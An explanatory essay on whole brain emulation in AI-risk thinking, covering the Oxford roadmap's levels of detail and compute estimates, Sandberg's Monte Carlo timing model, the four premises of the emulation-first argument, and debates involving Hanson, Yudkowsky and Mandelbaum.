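# Why AI risk thinkers stopped favoring whole brain emulation

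## Emulation, designed AI and the argument for getting emulation first

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying a mind into software. A laboratory would scan a particular brain in fine detail, build a computer model from the scan and run it. The model should then behave much as the original brain would have. This is often called uploading, and a single running copy is called an emulation, an upload or an "em". Nobody has come close to doing it with a human brain, but the idea was prominent in early writing about the dangers of advanced AI. From the 1990s to the early 2010s, many of the people most worried about machines more intelligent than humans thought emulation might well arrive before any other kind of human-level machine intelligence, and a good number hoped it would. Only a minority now hold either view.

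### How a brain would become software

The Oxford roadmap *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) divides emulation into scanning a brain, interpreting the scan and simulating the resulting model.

Scanning a brain in the necessary detail destroys it. Technicians treat the dead tissue with chemicals to preserve its structure, cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick, and image each section with an electron microscope. The images can show individual synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a complete set of images for one human brain would fill at least two zettabytes, or two billion terabytes.

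In the interpretation step, software follows each neuron from one section to the next and marks its synapses, and human proofreaders correct the mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and their connections. A working model needs more than a connectome, because electron microscope images reveal little of the chemistry that determines how strong a connection is or how readily a neuron fires. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore add a step before the scan, in which experimenters record neural activity in the living animal, then use the recordings first to tune the model and later to check it. In humans, such recordings cover only tiny patches of the brain, so researchers would have to infer the missing values from structure and molecular markers, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

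In the last step, each neuron is modeled as a small set of equations. In a simple version, the model neuron adds up its incoming signals and fires when the total crosses a threshold; more elaborate versions track the movement of ions through the cell's membrane. The computer calculates every neuron's state at one instant, passes the signals along the connections, and repeats this for the next instant. The model also needs a body and surroundings, real or simulated, to supply sensory input and receive its commands.

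A program can imitate a person without any of this, and the literature keeps the two cases apart. A *simulation* matches what a system does. An *emulation* matches what it does by reproducing the internal processes that make it do so. Sandberg and Bostrom give a formal version. Describe a system by its state *x*, which changes from moment to moment under a rule *f* and the current input *I*, and by its output *O*, which a second rule *g* reads off from the state:

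x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with its own rules *F* and *G*, simulates the first if, starting from a matching state and given the same inputs, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first if, in addition, *F* is the same rule as the first system's *f* once the states of the two systems are paired. No copy of a brain could meet this definition exactly, because brains are noisy and very probably chaotic, so tiny differences grow. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore accept a looser standard, under which the copy may diverge from the original as long as it stays within the range of what the original might have done under the same noise.

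Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. Such a model could convincingly reproduce the diarist's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it would most likely invent a memory. An emulation of the diarist would either recall the event, because the copied brain contains a trace of it, or report having no such memory. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the diarist's brain, so the model can only draw on patterns in the text.

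Much of the safety case for emulation depends on this. Its advocates expect a copy of a decent person to stay decent in untested circumstances, because whatever made the person decent is still running in the copy. A system that has only learned to match a person's outputs gives no such assurance outside the cases it learned from.

### Three routes to human-level machine intelligence

Emulation is one of several ways to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do nearly all the intellectual work that people do. *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) compares emulation with the two other ways that matter most in this literature.

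Emulation copies one person's entire brain. Designed AI, which older texts call "de novo AI", is built through engineering and training, and copies no particular brain. Eth treats it as the continuation of ordinary machine learning research, and it includes today's large language models, even though their artificial neurons owe something to neuroscience. Brain-inspired AI, or "neuromorphic AI", uses principles from the human brain, such as how it learns or plans, without copying any individual's brain.

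Brain-inspired AI and emulation draw on the same science, but Eth observes that brain-inspired AI requires more conceptual understanding of the brain, while emulation requires more detailed knowledge. Someone who understood how the cortex learns in general could build a brain-inspired machine without scanning anyone's brain. With a perfect scan and good models of single neurons, researchers might run an emulation while having little idea why it was intelligent. Some cases fall in between, such as a model of a generic human brain that doesn't correspond to any actual person.

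Eth plots expected safety against likeness to the brain as a J-shaped curve. Designed AI is the least brainlike, and its makers can at least shape it deliberately. As a system takes on more of the brain's architecture, it becomes messier and its makers find it harder to give it the values they want. Compassion and other human motives carry over only when the machine is very close to a faithful copy of a person. Brain-inspired AI sits at the bottom of the curve because it is messy but lacks those motives. Eth takes that ranking from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) judged brain-inspired AI the most dangerous of the three. The ranking rests on reasoning about machines that no one had built. It also causes most of the problems with the argument for emulation, because emulation, the safest route, shares so much of its research with brain-inspired AI, the most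 dangerous one.

### Who made the argument

The extropians were a network of technological optimists who, in the 1990s, discussed life extension, nanotechnology and uploading on a mailing list and in a magazine called *Extropy*. Robin Hanson's *If Uploads Come First* (1994), which appeared there, worked out how an economy of copyable workers might behave. Hanson later became an economist at George Mason University and the best-known writer on emulation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, from the same circle, cofounded the Singularity Institute in 2000. Its chief goal, according to the magazine Reason (2007), was to ensure that smarter-than-human AI would be friendly to humans. It was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005, and Anders Sandberg worked with him there on emulation until well into the next decade.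 FHI closed in 2024. Much of the arguing took place on two blogs. Hanson and Yudkowsky both wrote for Overcoming Bias, which began in 2006. In 2008 they and colleagues debated there how abruptly machine intelligence would change the world, and the researcher Carl Shulman contributed two guest posts on brain emulation. Yudkowsky started LessWrong, a blog open to anyone, in 2009. That year about 900 people attended the Singularity Institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and Reason described building AI on top of uploaded human brains as one way to make it friendly to humans.

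The core of this circle was small, and its members read one another's work and went to the same workshops. Any agreement among them about emulation is therefore weaker evidence than if they had reached it independently.

### The four premises

The position that the world would be safer if emulation came before other kinds of AGI, and that people should therefore hasten it, goes here by the name *emulation-first*. It is a case of differential technological development, Bostrom's term for speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones so that they arrive in a safer order. Its supporters seldom spelled out every step. Set out in full, the argument needs four premises:

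1. Emulation could arrive before AGI of other kinds.
2. A world that gets emulation first would handle later AI more safely.
3. Research aimed at emulation would hasten it more than it hastens dangerous brain-inspired AI.
4. Enough time remains for such research to matter.

Premise 1 requires only a real chance that emulation comes first. Many writers thought it probably would, but the argument does not need this stronger claim and is in one respect weaker with it. If emulation were nearly certain to come first, there would be little reason to spend money on speeding it up.

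Premise 2 is that the world would get through the later transition to designed AI more safely if it already had emulations. Almost everyone in this debate expected that somebody, quite possibly a team of emulations, would eventually build a designed AI far more capable than any human mind. Salamon (2011), in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, reports an informal poll at a workshop of the 2009 Singularity Summit in which the vast majority of participants agreed with the premise. One reason Salamon gives is that emulations could run fast and in many copies, which would make it easier to keep watch over less humanlike machines. Shulman was more divided. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganism*, a paper for the Singularity Institute, Shulman (2010) argued that copies of one person might form groups whose members would readily sacrifice themselves for the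 whole. Such groups could help the world solve its coordination problems, but they could also override human values.

Premise 3 is about *spillover*, the tendency of emulation research to produce brain-inspired AI along the way. A little algebra shows how much it has to carry. Let S<sub>E</sub>, S<sub>D</sub> and S<sub>B</sub> stand for the chance that things go well if emulation, designed AI or brain-inspired AI comes first. Suppose a research programme raises the probability that emulation comes first by *e* and the probability that brain-inspired AI comes first by *b*, both at the expense of designed AI. If the programme alters nothing else, the overall chance of a good outcome changes by

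e × (S<sub>E</sub> − S<sub>D</sub>) − b × (S<sub>D</sub> − S<sub>B</sub>)

Suppose, for illustration, that compared with designed AI, emulation is ten percentage points safer and brain-inspired AI is twenty points more dangerous. To reduce risk overall, the programme must then shift more than two points of probability to emulation for every point it shifts to brain-inspired AI. A programme can speed up emulation a lot and still fail this test. Eth sets a stricter condition, and favours speeding up emulation only if that does not raise the chance of brain-inspired AI coming first.

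Unlike the other premises, premise 4 can become false over time. A human emulation would need new instruments, trained people and years of practice on smaller brains. A larger research budget might change the order of arrival if designed AGI is forty years off, but no plausible budget would if it is four years off. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. Extra money could therefore make a visible difference, but the field would have to grow a great deal before it could compete with the AI industry.

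### Forecast and preference

Premise 1 is a forecast about technology and premise 2 states a preference, or at least the grounds for one, so different evidence bears on each. A breakthrough in machine learning can make it much less likely that emulation will come first without changing whether that would have been a good thing. Similarly, someone who came to see a society of emulations as dangerous would have no reason to change their estimate of when scanners will be good enough.

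In his 1994 essay, Hanson called it "rather likely" that designing intelligence from scratch would prove very hard, and that people would learn to copy brains before they learned to design minds. He considered what would follow, and recommended that society accept uploads, or at worst tax them, because total wealth would grow. He did not argue that emulations might make a later AI safer.

Others drew the opposite conclusion from Hanson's economics. In *How safe are uploads*, a discussion on LessWrong, one participant asked why anyone should fund the Singularity Institute instead of emulation research. Another replied that Hanson's arguments were very convincing and implied an "extremely grim" outcome, in which copies would multiply until each earned barely enough to exist. This objection to favoring emulation doesn't depend on how soon emulation arrives. Bostrom took emulation seriously enough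 to help write the Oxford roadmap, but by 2014, on Eth's reading of *Superintelligence*, he leaned towards getting designed AI first. Getting emulation first would mean having to survive two dangerous transitions, instead of perhaps only one with designed AI.

Eth thinks that getting emulation before designed AI would be better, but he does not predict it, and he doubts that anyone will achieve emulation at all without probes small enough to study the inside of synapses in a living brain. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and opposes research towards emulation. It grants that a finished human emulation would be very helpful and might even prevent a catastrophe from AGI. But it argues that a project that solved anywhere from 5% to 95% of the problems on the way would mostly speed up AI, and that a project that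 makes any progress is far more likely to stop in that range than to finish. The post thus accepts premise 2 but rejects premise 3.

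## The Oxford roadmap and the claim that a brain can be copied without being understood

In the 2000s, AI researchers had no agreed list of what a machine would need to think as well as a person. Such a list seemed to exist for emulation, and this contrast provided much of the support for premise 1, that emulation could arrive before other kinds of AGI. In the introduction to their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that emulation appears to have a well-defined goal that extrapolations of current technology could reach, whereas AI offers no "clear metric" of how far it still has to go. If they were right, observers could track progress toward emulation and estimate when it would arrive, which they could not do for designed AI.

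The roadmap came out of a workshop that FHI hosted in Oxford on 26 and 27 May 2007. Sandberg and Bostrom circulated a white paper to the participants, revised it using their suggestions and published it in October 2008, when IEET (2008), an institute that Bostrom chaired, announced it. The organizers limited the agenda to what a project would have to build, leaving out economics, ethics and the philosophy of mind. The acknowledgements list thirteen participants. Some worked on brain imaging or neural modeling, but the group also included Hanson and two nanotechnology theorists, Ralph Merkle and Robert Freitas, so it was probably friendlier to emulation than a random sample of neuroscientists.

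Sandberg and Bostrom knew that it is easy to be vague about a technology nobody can build yet. Much of their roadmap therefore lists untested assumptions and experiments that would test them, following the writer Nick Szabo, who asks designers of such technologies to do this.

### Copying the parts

The roadmap's central argument is that emulating a brain requires knowing how it is arranged and how its parts respond to signals, but not why it is arranged that way or what each part contributes to thought. The builders would need a database of the brain's components and the local rules by which each component changes state from moment to moment. The behavior of the whole brain should then emerge when the program runs, whether or not the builders can explain it.

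Sandberg and Bostrom illustrate this with coherent oscillations, in which many neurons fire in rhythm. Suppose the brain uses these oscillations to bind separate concepts. A programmer who had never heard of this theory would still reproduce the effect, as long as the oscillations arise from properties of neurons and connections that the model includes.

*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* argues that researchers don't need a complete theory of intelligence before they can emulate a brain. They would still need to understand enough to decide which data matter, and to know enough about sleep, memory or perception to judge whether a simulated brain is working properly.

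Shores (2011), in *Misbehaving Machines*, observes that whole brain emulation can succeed only if certain philosophical assumptions are true. Holists about the brain reject one of these, the assumption that a brain can be copied without being understood. They argue that if what each part does depends on what the whole is doing, nobody can specify the parts without first understanding the whole. Sandberg and Bostrom could fairly answer that a model in which every neuron responds to the signals that reach it already includes influences from the rest of the brain. The holists' objection holds only if the whole acts on a part through something the model omits.

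Whether a model omits something important depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call *scale separation*. Two scales are separate when events on the smaller one affect the larger one only through a few summary quantities. An engineer can emulate an old computer by copying its bits, without modeling the electric currents that carry them. Turbulence lacks this separation, so predicting its large movements exactly would mean simulating all the small ones. Emulation requires the brain to have scale separation at some level of detail between atoms and whole regions. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that if no such level exists, emulation is infeasible. They also cite a possible reason for doubt, an experiment in which stimulating individual neurons influenced an animal's sensory decisions.

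### Eleven levels of detail

The workshop discussed where the separation might lie using a scale proposed by one participant, the neuroscientist John Fiala. The roadmap adapts this scale into eleven levels. Level 1 represents the mind as high-level information processing, like classic AI programs. Level 4 models each neuron's firing and the changing state of its synapses. Level 5 adds electrical detail, including the ion channels in the membrane, and divides each neuron into many small compartments. Level 6 adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules, and level 7 adds proteins and gene expression. Level 11 is quantum mechanics.

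In an informal poll, the participants roughly agreed on levels 4 to 6. Two were more optimistic, and two others thought an early emulation might need some elements from levels 8 or 9. Fiala considered level 4 the minimum for capturing an individual brain and thought level 6 or deeper was probably necessary to capture everything that ion channels and chemical signals contribute to the computation. The group also agreed on a scanning resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres.

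For levels 3 to 10, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated how much computing a human brain would need. At level 5 they assumed 10<sup>15</sup> compartments, each needing about 10<sup>3</sup> operations at every time step, with 10<sup>4</sup> time steps a second:

10<sup>15</sup> × 10<sup>3</sup> × 10<sup>4</sup> = 10<sup>22</sup> operations per second

The roadmap then extended past trends in the price of computing to find the earliest year in which a project could afford a machine of that power. The price of a given level of performance had fallen tenfold about every 6.4 years for commodity computers and about every 3.7 years for supercomputers.

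| Level | Operations per second | Earliest year, commodity trend | Earliest year, supercomputer trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Average activity of groups of neurons | 10<sup>15</sup> | 2023 | 2008 |
| 4. Spiking neurons | 10<sup>18</sup> | 2042 | 2019 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | 10<sup>22</sup> | 2068 | 2033 |
| 6. Small molecules | 10<sup>25</sup> | 2087 | 2044 |
| 7. Proteins | 10<sup>26</sup> | 2093 | 2048 |
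| 10. Single molecules | 10<sup>43</sup> | 2201 | 2111 |

The roadmap labels both sets of dates as being for a $1 million machine, but the supercomputer dates seem to be mistaken. They fit a budget of about $100 million, roughly the price of Roadrunner, the fastest computer of 2008. For a $1 million machine, the price trend in the roadmap's appendix puts each of these dates about seven years later, with level 5 in 2041.

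Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if level 5 is enough, human emulation should be possible before mid-century. Memory was a smaller obstacle, since they expected that $1 million would buy enough of it for levels 4 and 5 by 2019.

The dates depend heavily on the level of detail chosen for the emulation, and nobody knew which level to choose. Between levels 4 and 6, the range that the poll favored, the computing requirement grows ten-million-fold and the dates run from 2019 to 2087. The earlier estimates that the roadmap collects differ even more. Merkle scaled up from the retina and got 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second for the whole brain, while another estimate, which treated the protein tubes inside neurons as computing elements, came to 10<sup>28</sup>. Later estimates have not settled the question.

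### What could be measured

A project can at least find out which level of detail it needs by trying several on a small nervous system and comparing the results. The roadmap therefore proposes emulating a series of animals, starting with one such as the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, and continuing through insects or snails, mice and larger mammals to humans. Each stage includes a test. For example, experimenters could train a snail before scanning it, then check whether the emulation still showed the trained response. Animal emulations would also give advance warning of human ones. A mouse brain has about 0.1% as many synapses as a human brain, so on computing power alone, mouse emulations should come 11 to 19 years before human ones.

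Having a series of milestones gave emulation an advantage over the AI of 2008, which had no comparable series that everyone would have accepted as steps toward general intelligence. In a talk abstract published by the Oxford Martin School, Sandberg described emulation as a challenge defined well enough that one could analyze its feasibility "and possibly even timescales".

The milestones do not show how quickly a project will reach them, and progress is easier to forecast for some of the three technologies than for others. In 2008, progress in the computers needed for simulation was easy to forecast, because a huge market paid for them and decades of price data existed. Microscopy, image processing and neural modeling depended on research grants and niche customers. Some tasks had hardly any support outside emulation itself, such as handling large volumes of brain tissue and inferring a synapse's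 strength from an image. Sandberg and Bostrom say these tasks are the hardest to forecast, because few people work on them and little drives their progress. They also note that extra money can readily buy more scanners and computers but does less to fill gaps in neuroscience.

So progress was harder to measure well on the part of the problem that only emulation researchers would solve than on the part that was already advancing on its own. In their closing discussion, Sandberg and Bostrom nevertheless name computing power and the funding of large scanning facilities as the factors most likely to hold emulation back. *The prospects of whole brain emulation within the next half-century* (Eth, Foust and Whale, 2013) instead identifies two main uncertainties, neither of which has a trend line to extrapolate: the development of minuscule probes that could record from living brains, and whether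 the culture around emulation would be cooperative or competitive.

The roadmap was presented as a first draft. The Carboncopies Foundation (2019), which promotes emulation research, reconvened some of the original participants to begin work on an "updated and corrected" version.

### Sandberg's timing model

In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) turned the roadmap's estimates into a probability distribution for when emulation will arrive. A Monte Carlo model runs a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs and counts how often each result occurs. Sandberg assumed that emulation arrives once a project can afford enough computing power, scan a whole human brain and turn the scan into a working model.

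1. Draw a level of detail, centered on detailed electrophysiology with a variance of one level, and convert it into a computing requirement *C* using the roadmap's estimates.
2. Draw a computing budget *B* between $1 million and $1 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely.
3. Draw a future for computer prices. Sandberg resampled historical data and fitted an S-shaped curve, which rises quickly and then levels off as hardware approaches physical limits. This gives *M(t)*, the computing power that a dollar buys in year *t*.
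4. Find the first year in which *M(t)* × *B* reaches *C*. This is the hardware date.
5. Draw a year within the next thirty in which serious work on scanning begins, then add a random delay to get the scanning date. The delay comes from a bell curve with a mean of 10 years and a standard deviation of 10, with any negative values made positive. Sandberg chose it by analogy with the Human Genome Project.
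6. Add a separate delay to the same starting year to get the neuroscience date. This draw has a standard deviation of 30 years, because Sandberg considered the step the hardest to estimate.
7. Take the latest of the three dates:

T<sub>emulation</sub> = max(T<sub>hardware</sub>, T<sub>scanning</sub>, T<sub>neuroscience</sub>)

Working one run by hand shows how the inputs combine to give a date. Suppose the draws give level 5, so that *C* is 10<sup>22</sup> operations per second, and a budget of $100 million. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example uses the roadmap's steady commodity trend instead of Sandberg's S-curve. On that trend, a $1 million budget suffices in 2068. A budget 100 times larger suffices about 13 years earlier, the time prices take to fall tenfold twice, so the hardware date is 2055. Suppose also that scanning and neuroscience work both begin in 2026, with scanning taking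 14 years and neuroscience 23. Scanning is then ready in 2040 and neuroscience in 2049. Hardware is the bottleneck, so emulation arrives in 2055.

Changing one draw can change the result. If the brain requires level 6, the hardware date moves to 2074 and the arrival date moves with it. If prices follow the faster supercomputer trend, $100 million buys a level 5 machine by 2033. The project must then wait for neuroscience until 2049, by which time its computers could run many copies at once.

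Sandberg ran 100,000 such scenarios. Among those in which emulation arrives, 2.4% have it before 2040, a quarter by 2053, half by 2064 and three quarters by 2080. Hardware is the last requirement to be met in 56% of cases, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. In a fifth of all scenarios computers never become powerful enough, so the model's overall chance of emulation by 2064 is closer to 40% than 50%. This estimate excludes the possibility that the problem of interpreting scans has no solution, because Sandberg thought nobody could estimate how likely that is.

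The appendices show that two reasonable ways of projecting hardware alone give medians half a century apart, even though computing was supposed to be the predictable part of the forecast. With a different set of historical data, the median moves to 2059, but computers never become good enough in 51% of scenarios. With a plain exponential in place of the S-curve, the median is 2115, because the exponential follows the slower long-run average and misses the acceleration after 2000.

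Sandberg wrote that progress on an open-ended scientific problem most likely cannot be estimated, because nobody knows which past projects it resembles until much of the work is done. He called the model's results in many ways a combination of his own guesses and recommended treating them very cautiously. The model is still useful because anyone who disagrees with a guess can replace it and see how the results change, but it cannot make up for knowledge of neuroscience missing from its inputs.

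### An "engineering" problem

Writers on AI risk quickly took up the roadmap's contrast. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute used it in "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", a chapter for an academic volume on the singularity. Muehlhauser, posting on LessWrong as lukeprog, began drafting the analysis publicly in November 2011 with *Toward an overview analysis of intelligence explosion*. By the end of March 2012, he had released a preprint through *Draft of Muehlhauser & Salamon, 'Intelligence Explosion'*.

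One of the drafts argued that emulation "may be largely an 'engineering' problem", and therefore more predictable than other kinds of AI, because it would mostly scale up existing technologies such as microscopy and large simulations of cortex. Muehlhauser and Salamon said nobody knew what groundwork designed AI needed or how long that groundwork would take. To support their claim about emulation, they quoted the roadmap's closing discussion, which says that emulation at the level of neurons and synapses needs only modest improvements in microscope resolution and business-as-usual progress in computing. The same passage calls for a research push on inferring how neurons and synapses function, which is harder to describe as scaling up.

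A reader on LessWrong replied that the argument applies only to the latest likely date for emulation, and suggested narrowing the claim to say that this date is more predictable for emulation than for other AI. If emulation can be reached by scaling up existing technology, trends may show the date by which it should have happened even without new inventions. Trends are much less useful for predicting the earliest date, because a new scanning method or a discovery about neurons could bring emulation forward at any time.

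Sandberg's model supports this. In the runs where emulation arrives earlier, scanning or neuroscience tends to finish last, and those are the inputs with the least evidence behind them. Sandberg warned that when neuroscience is the limit, a breakthrough could come suddenly, long after society had stopped paying attention because the field seemed stuck. The latest date is also uncertain, since it holds only if prices keep falling and the brain turns out not to need a much deeper level of detail.

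Predictability gives the emulation-first argument only limited support, because Premise 1 compares two arrival dates. A reliable latest date for emulation would show that it comes first only if designed AI were known to take longer, and the people who contrasted the two on predictability insisted that nobody could predict when designed AI would arrive.

The same reader also briefly questioned Muehlhauser and Salamon's assumption that the builders of a designed AI must first learn what general intelligence requires. The reader said people might build an "opaque" AI, one whose workings they did not understand, before they understood intelligence. If so, emulation was not the only approach that could work without a theory of the mind.

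### Mandelbaum's objection

In *Everything and More* (2022), the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum disputes the idea that emulation has a clear measure of progress. He thinks it appears to have one because researchers can see how far they are from a complete wiring diagram of the brain. He argues that a wiring diagram is not enough, so emulation does not have this advantage over other routes.

Mandelbaum draws most of his evidence from brain chemistry. Serotonin, dopamine and many other substances alter how neurons behave and can activate or silence a whole circuit, but a connectome leaves them out. In *C. elegans*, these substances act on every neuron and synapse. Biologists mapped the worm's wiring in 1986, but he writes that they still have little idea what its connections do. Drugs can make a person calm, excited or sleepy, probably without changing the connectome.

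Anyone who accepts this, he says, has two options. One is to say that the mind depends on functions below the level of the neuron, in which case emulators would have to learn and copy far more, perhaps down to individual molecules. The other is to accept the biological theory of consciousness, associated with the philosopher Ned Block, which holds that conscious experience requires the brain's particular biological machinery. A software copy would then lack experience. Mandelbaum suspects that it would also lack desires, since wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, and that without desires it might have no real beliefs. Its makers would have a "giant calculator" that they could neither motivate nor understand. He claims only that the biological theory remains a serious contender, not that it is true. He concludes that emulation is "at best, no more compelling" than other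 far-flung routes to superintelligence.

Hanson replied in a blog post, *J. Phil. Critique of Ems*. He pointed out that Mandelbaum never examines the other routes, so the comparison in the conclusion is unsupported. He added that in more than thirty years of reading about emulation he had never seen a discussion that ignored detail inside the neuron, and that most people had expected the wiring alone to be insufficient. The roadmap supports him, since its participants favored levels 4 to 6, all of which go beyond a wiring diagram, and level 6 explicitly includes neurotransmitters.

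Hanson also rejected the argument about motivation. An emulation, by definition, responds to any situation as the original person would, so employers could train, instruct and reward it as they do human workers, without knowing whether it felt anything. A former student of Mandelbaum's objected in the comments that Hanson had misread the paper, because Mandelbaum expects a copy of the connectome to behave differently from the original, perhaps as a "sickly sloth" in place of an energetic person. That seems a fair reading of at least part of the paper. But a copy that behaves so differently has failed as an emulation, which would show that its builders copied the brain in too little detail. The biological theory of consciousness would still matter a great deal to someone hoping to survive as an upload, but it has little bearing on when a working emulation could arrive.

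Mandelbaum also conflates two requirements that the roadmap separates. He holds that the deeper the relevant level, the more researchers will need to know. Sandberg and Bostrom agree that deeper levels require more data and computing, but they expect the need for *theory* to shrink toward the bottom of the scale, because basic mechanics is much better understood than the workings of brain regions. Simulating every molecule would require almost no neuroscience but an impossibly powerful computer. The middle levels, around 5 to 7, are awkward because a project would need both enormous amounts of data and a good grasp of complicated cell biology. The workshop participants favored a range that includes levels 5 and 6.

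His objection to the metric itself is sound. Researchers can count the neurons they have mapped and the operations their computers perform, but they can't say what fraction of the task remains unless they know which level of detail is sufficient. Nobody knew that in 2008. In *Functional tests to guide complex "fidelity" tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (2025), Linssen and Koene, who had attended the Oxford workshop eighteen years earlier, were still looking for tests that would help researchers choose a level.

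## Robin Hanson's case that designed AI would be slower

Premise 1 also depends on how long designed AI would take. Robin Hanson has argued for more than thirty years that it would probably take longer than emulation. He worked on AI from 1985 to 1993, at Lockheed and then at NASA, and became convinced that impressive demonstrations were a poor guide to how far the field had to go.

### The 1994 essay

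*If Uploads Come First* is mostly about what would follow if people copied brains before they could design a human-level AI. Its reasons for expecting this order take up only a few paragraphs. Hanson thought computers might well match the brain's computing power long before anyone knew how to program them with human intelligence. By 1994, programmers could do much more with a thirty-year-old computer than its first users had managed. Similarly, computers as powerful as the brain might run for years before anyone wrote software that made full use of them. During those years, people might learn to copy a brain.

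Hanson compared brain emulation to porting a program, which means moving it to a new kind of computer. Someone who knows the programming language can port a program without knowing how it works, whereas designing an AI is more like writing a program from scratch. The analogy explains why emulation could be easier, but it doesn't show that designing AI would be slow. Hanson based that claim on his impression from nine years of AI research, and he conceded in a footnote that many AI researchers disagreed.

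The order of arrival also matters to the essay's economic argument. Investors would pay a lot to create the first uploads because uploads could do people's jobs, but they would have less reason to if designed AI could already do those jobs. In Hanson's example, an uploaded contract lawyer might agree to be copied if the copy could repay the loan for its hardware and still earn enough to find life worth living. If a few lawyers reason this way and nobody stops them, they keep making copies until wages in contract law fall to the lowest that any of them will accept. A large share of all contract lawyers would then be copies of one person. This competition would also favor uploads with unusual values. Ordinary workers' wages would fall too, but total wealth would rise, so people who owned shares or property could stop working and still get richer.

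Hanson also encouraged researchers to speed up uploading, because computers would keep getting cheaper until it arrived. A late transition would therefore be more sudden, and the first few people copied would have a bigger lead over everyone else.

### The debate with Yudkowsky

Hanson's 2008 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky was mainly about whether one project could suddenly overtake the rest of the world, a scenario known as "foom". Yudkowsky thought a project could do this with a designed AI able to improve its own program. Each improvement would help the AI make the next, so it might go from unimpressive to far beyond human ability within weeks or less. Hanson also expected a sharp acceleration, but across a whole economy.

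Hanson based this on the history of growth. In *The Age of Em*, a talk about his later book of the same name, he says the human economy doubled about every quarter of a million years under foraging, every thousand years under farming, and every fifteen years or so in the industrial era. Another jump of similar size would produce an economy that doubles about once a month.

Emulation could explain such a jump without any discovery about how intelligence works, because factories could then make workers as fast as they make machines. In Hanson's scenario, an emulation is a black box that its owners can copy, erase or run faster but cannot edit. The company with the first emulation might earn a fortune, but it could not quickly make the emulation much smarter.

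Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what makes a mind capable. Hanson thought accumulated knowledge mattered most, and he defended Cyc, a project whose staff had been entering common-sense facts into a computer by hand since 1984. Yudkowsky put more weight on a few deep insights into learning and reasoning. If Hanson was right, designed AI would build up its abilities slowly, and emulation would have plenty of time to arrive first. But his case against foom didn't depend on emulation coming first, because he thought foom was unlikely for designed AI too.

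### Asking researchers how far they had come

In 2012, Hanson began collecting evidence on how fast AI was progressing. That August he attended a conference on uncertainty in AI, the subject of his early research, and compared the field with what he remembered from twenty-one years before. In his post *AI Progress Estimate*, he guessed that in twenty years the field had covered 5–10% of the distance from its starting point to human ability, without noticeably speeding up. A few other veterans at the conference roughly agreed. Over the next five years, he added answers from fourteen more researchers to the post.

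If progress continues at the same rate, dividing the years that have passed by the fraction covered gives the length of the whole journey:

20 years ÷ 0.10 = 200 years

20 years ÷ 0.05 = 400 years

Twenty of those years had already passed by 2012, so 180 to 380 remained, which puts human-level ability between 2192 and 2392. Hanson gave an estimate of two to four centuries for a typical subfield. He thought a broadly capable AI would take even longer, since it would probably need human-level ability in most subfields.

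The individual answers varied widely. Melanie Mitchell said 5% for analogical reasoning. Claire Cardie said 20% for natural language processing, which implies a century in all. Wendy Hall said less than 1% for computer-assisted training, which implies more than two thousand years. Boi Faltings said computers had passed human ability twenty years earlier in constraint satisfaction, which means finding a solution that meets a list of requirements.

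The research group AI Impacts later ran the same calculation on the whole set. Its *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (2020) gives a median of 372 years from 2020, or the year 2392. A 5% answer from 2012, such as Mitchell's, gives the same result, because 5% progress in twenty years implies 400 years in total, of which twenty had passed by 2012 and another eight by 2020.

### What the extrapolation takes for granted

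The calculation works only if progress continues at a constant rate. Suppose instead that a field covers 5% of the distance in its first twenty years and then doubles its pace every twenty years. It covers 10%, 20% and 40% in the next three periods, and arrives in under 90 years instead of 400.

Hanson asked about acceleration for this reason. In 2012 nobody had noticed any, but some later respondents had. In the table in AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey*, four of the nine answers on this point report acceleration, and three of those four are the most recent. David Kelley in 2015, and Henry Kautz and Jeff Legault in 2016, each said that progress had sped up within the previous two to five years. Kautz was talking about language, where AI systems have since departed furthest from the slow trend.

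Computing power gives another reason to doubt a constant rate of progress. In the twenty years before the survey, the computing available to AI researchers grew roughly a thousandfold. If that growth produced 5% of the progress needed, the remaining 95% would require nineteen more thousandfold increases, a factor of 10<sup>57</sup>. Critics who used actual trends in computer prices and economic growth got about 10<sup>53</sup>. Such a machine could perform far more computation than it took for human intelligence to evolve, so they concluded that something was wrong with the extrapolation. Most of the progress researchers perceive probably comes late, as with the growth of an investment. At 10% a year, money takes only 24 years to grow from a tenth of its target to the full amount, however long the first tenth took.

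One possible reply is that AI lacked ideas, and that no amount of hardware would have supplied them. This reply is awkward for Hanson because he has suggested that hardware drives much of the progress in algorithms by letting researchers try more ideas.

Hanson's respondents also needed to know how far their subfields were from human ability. A researcher who says that analogical reasoning has come 5% of the way needs some idea of what the other 95% involves, and nobody had done that work yet. Hanson asked people to judge their field as they would have defined it twenty years earlier, so that they wouldn't inflate its progress by redefining it to fit its successes. But this also ties the forecast to a twenty-year-old division of the subject. AI Impacts' calculation assumes that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level. It might arrive sooner if strength in a few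 subfields is enough, or later if it depends on subfields that don't exist yet.

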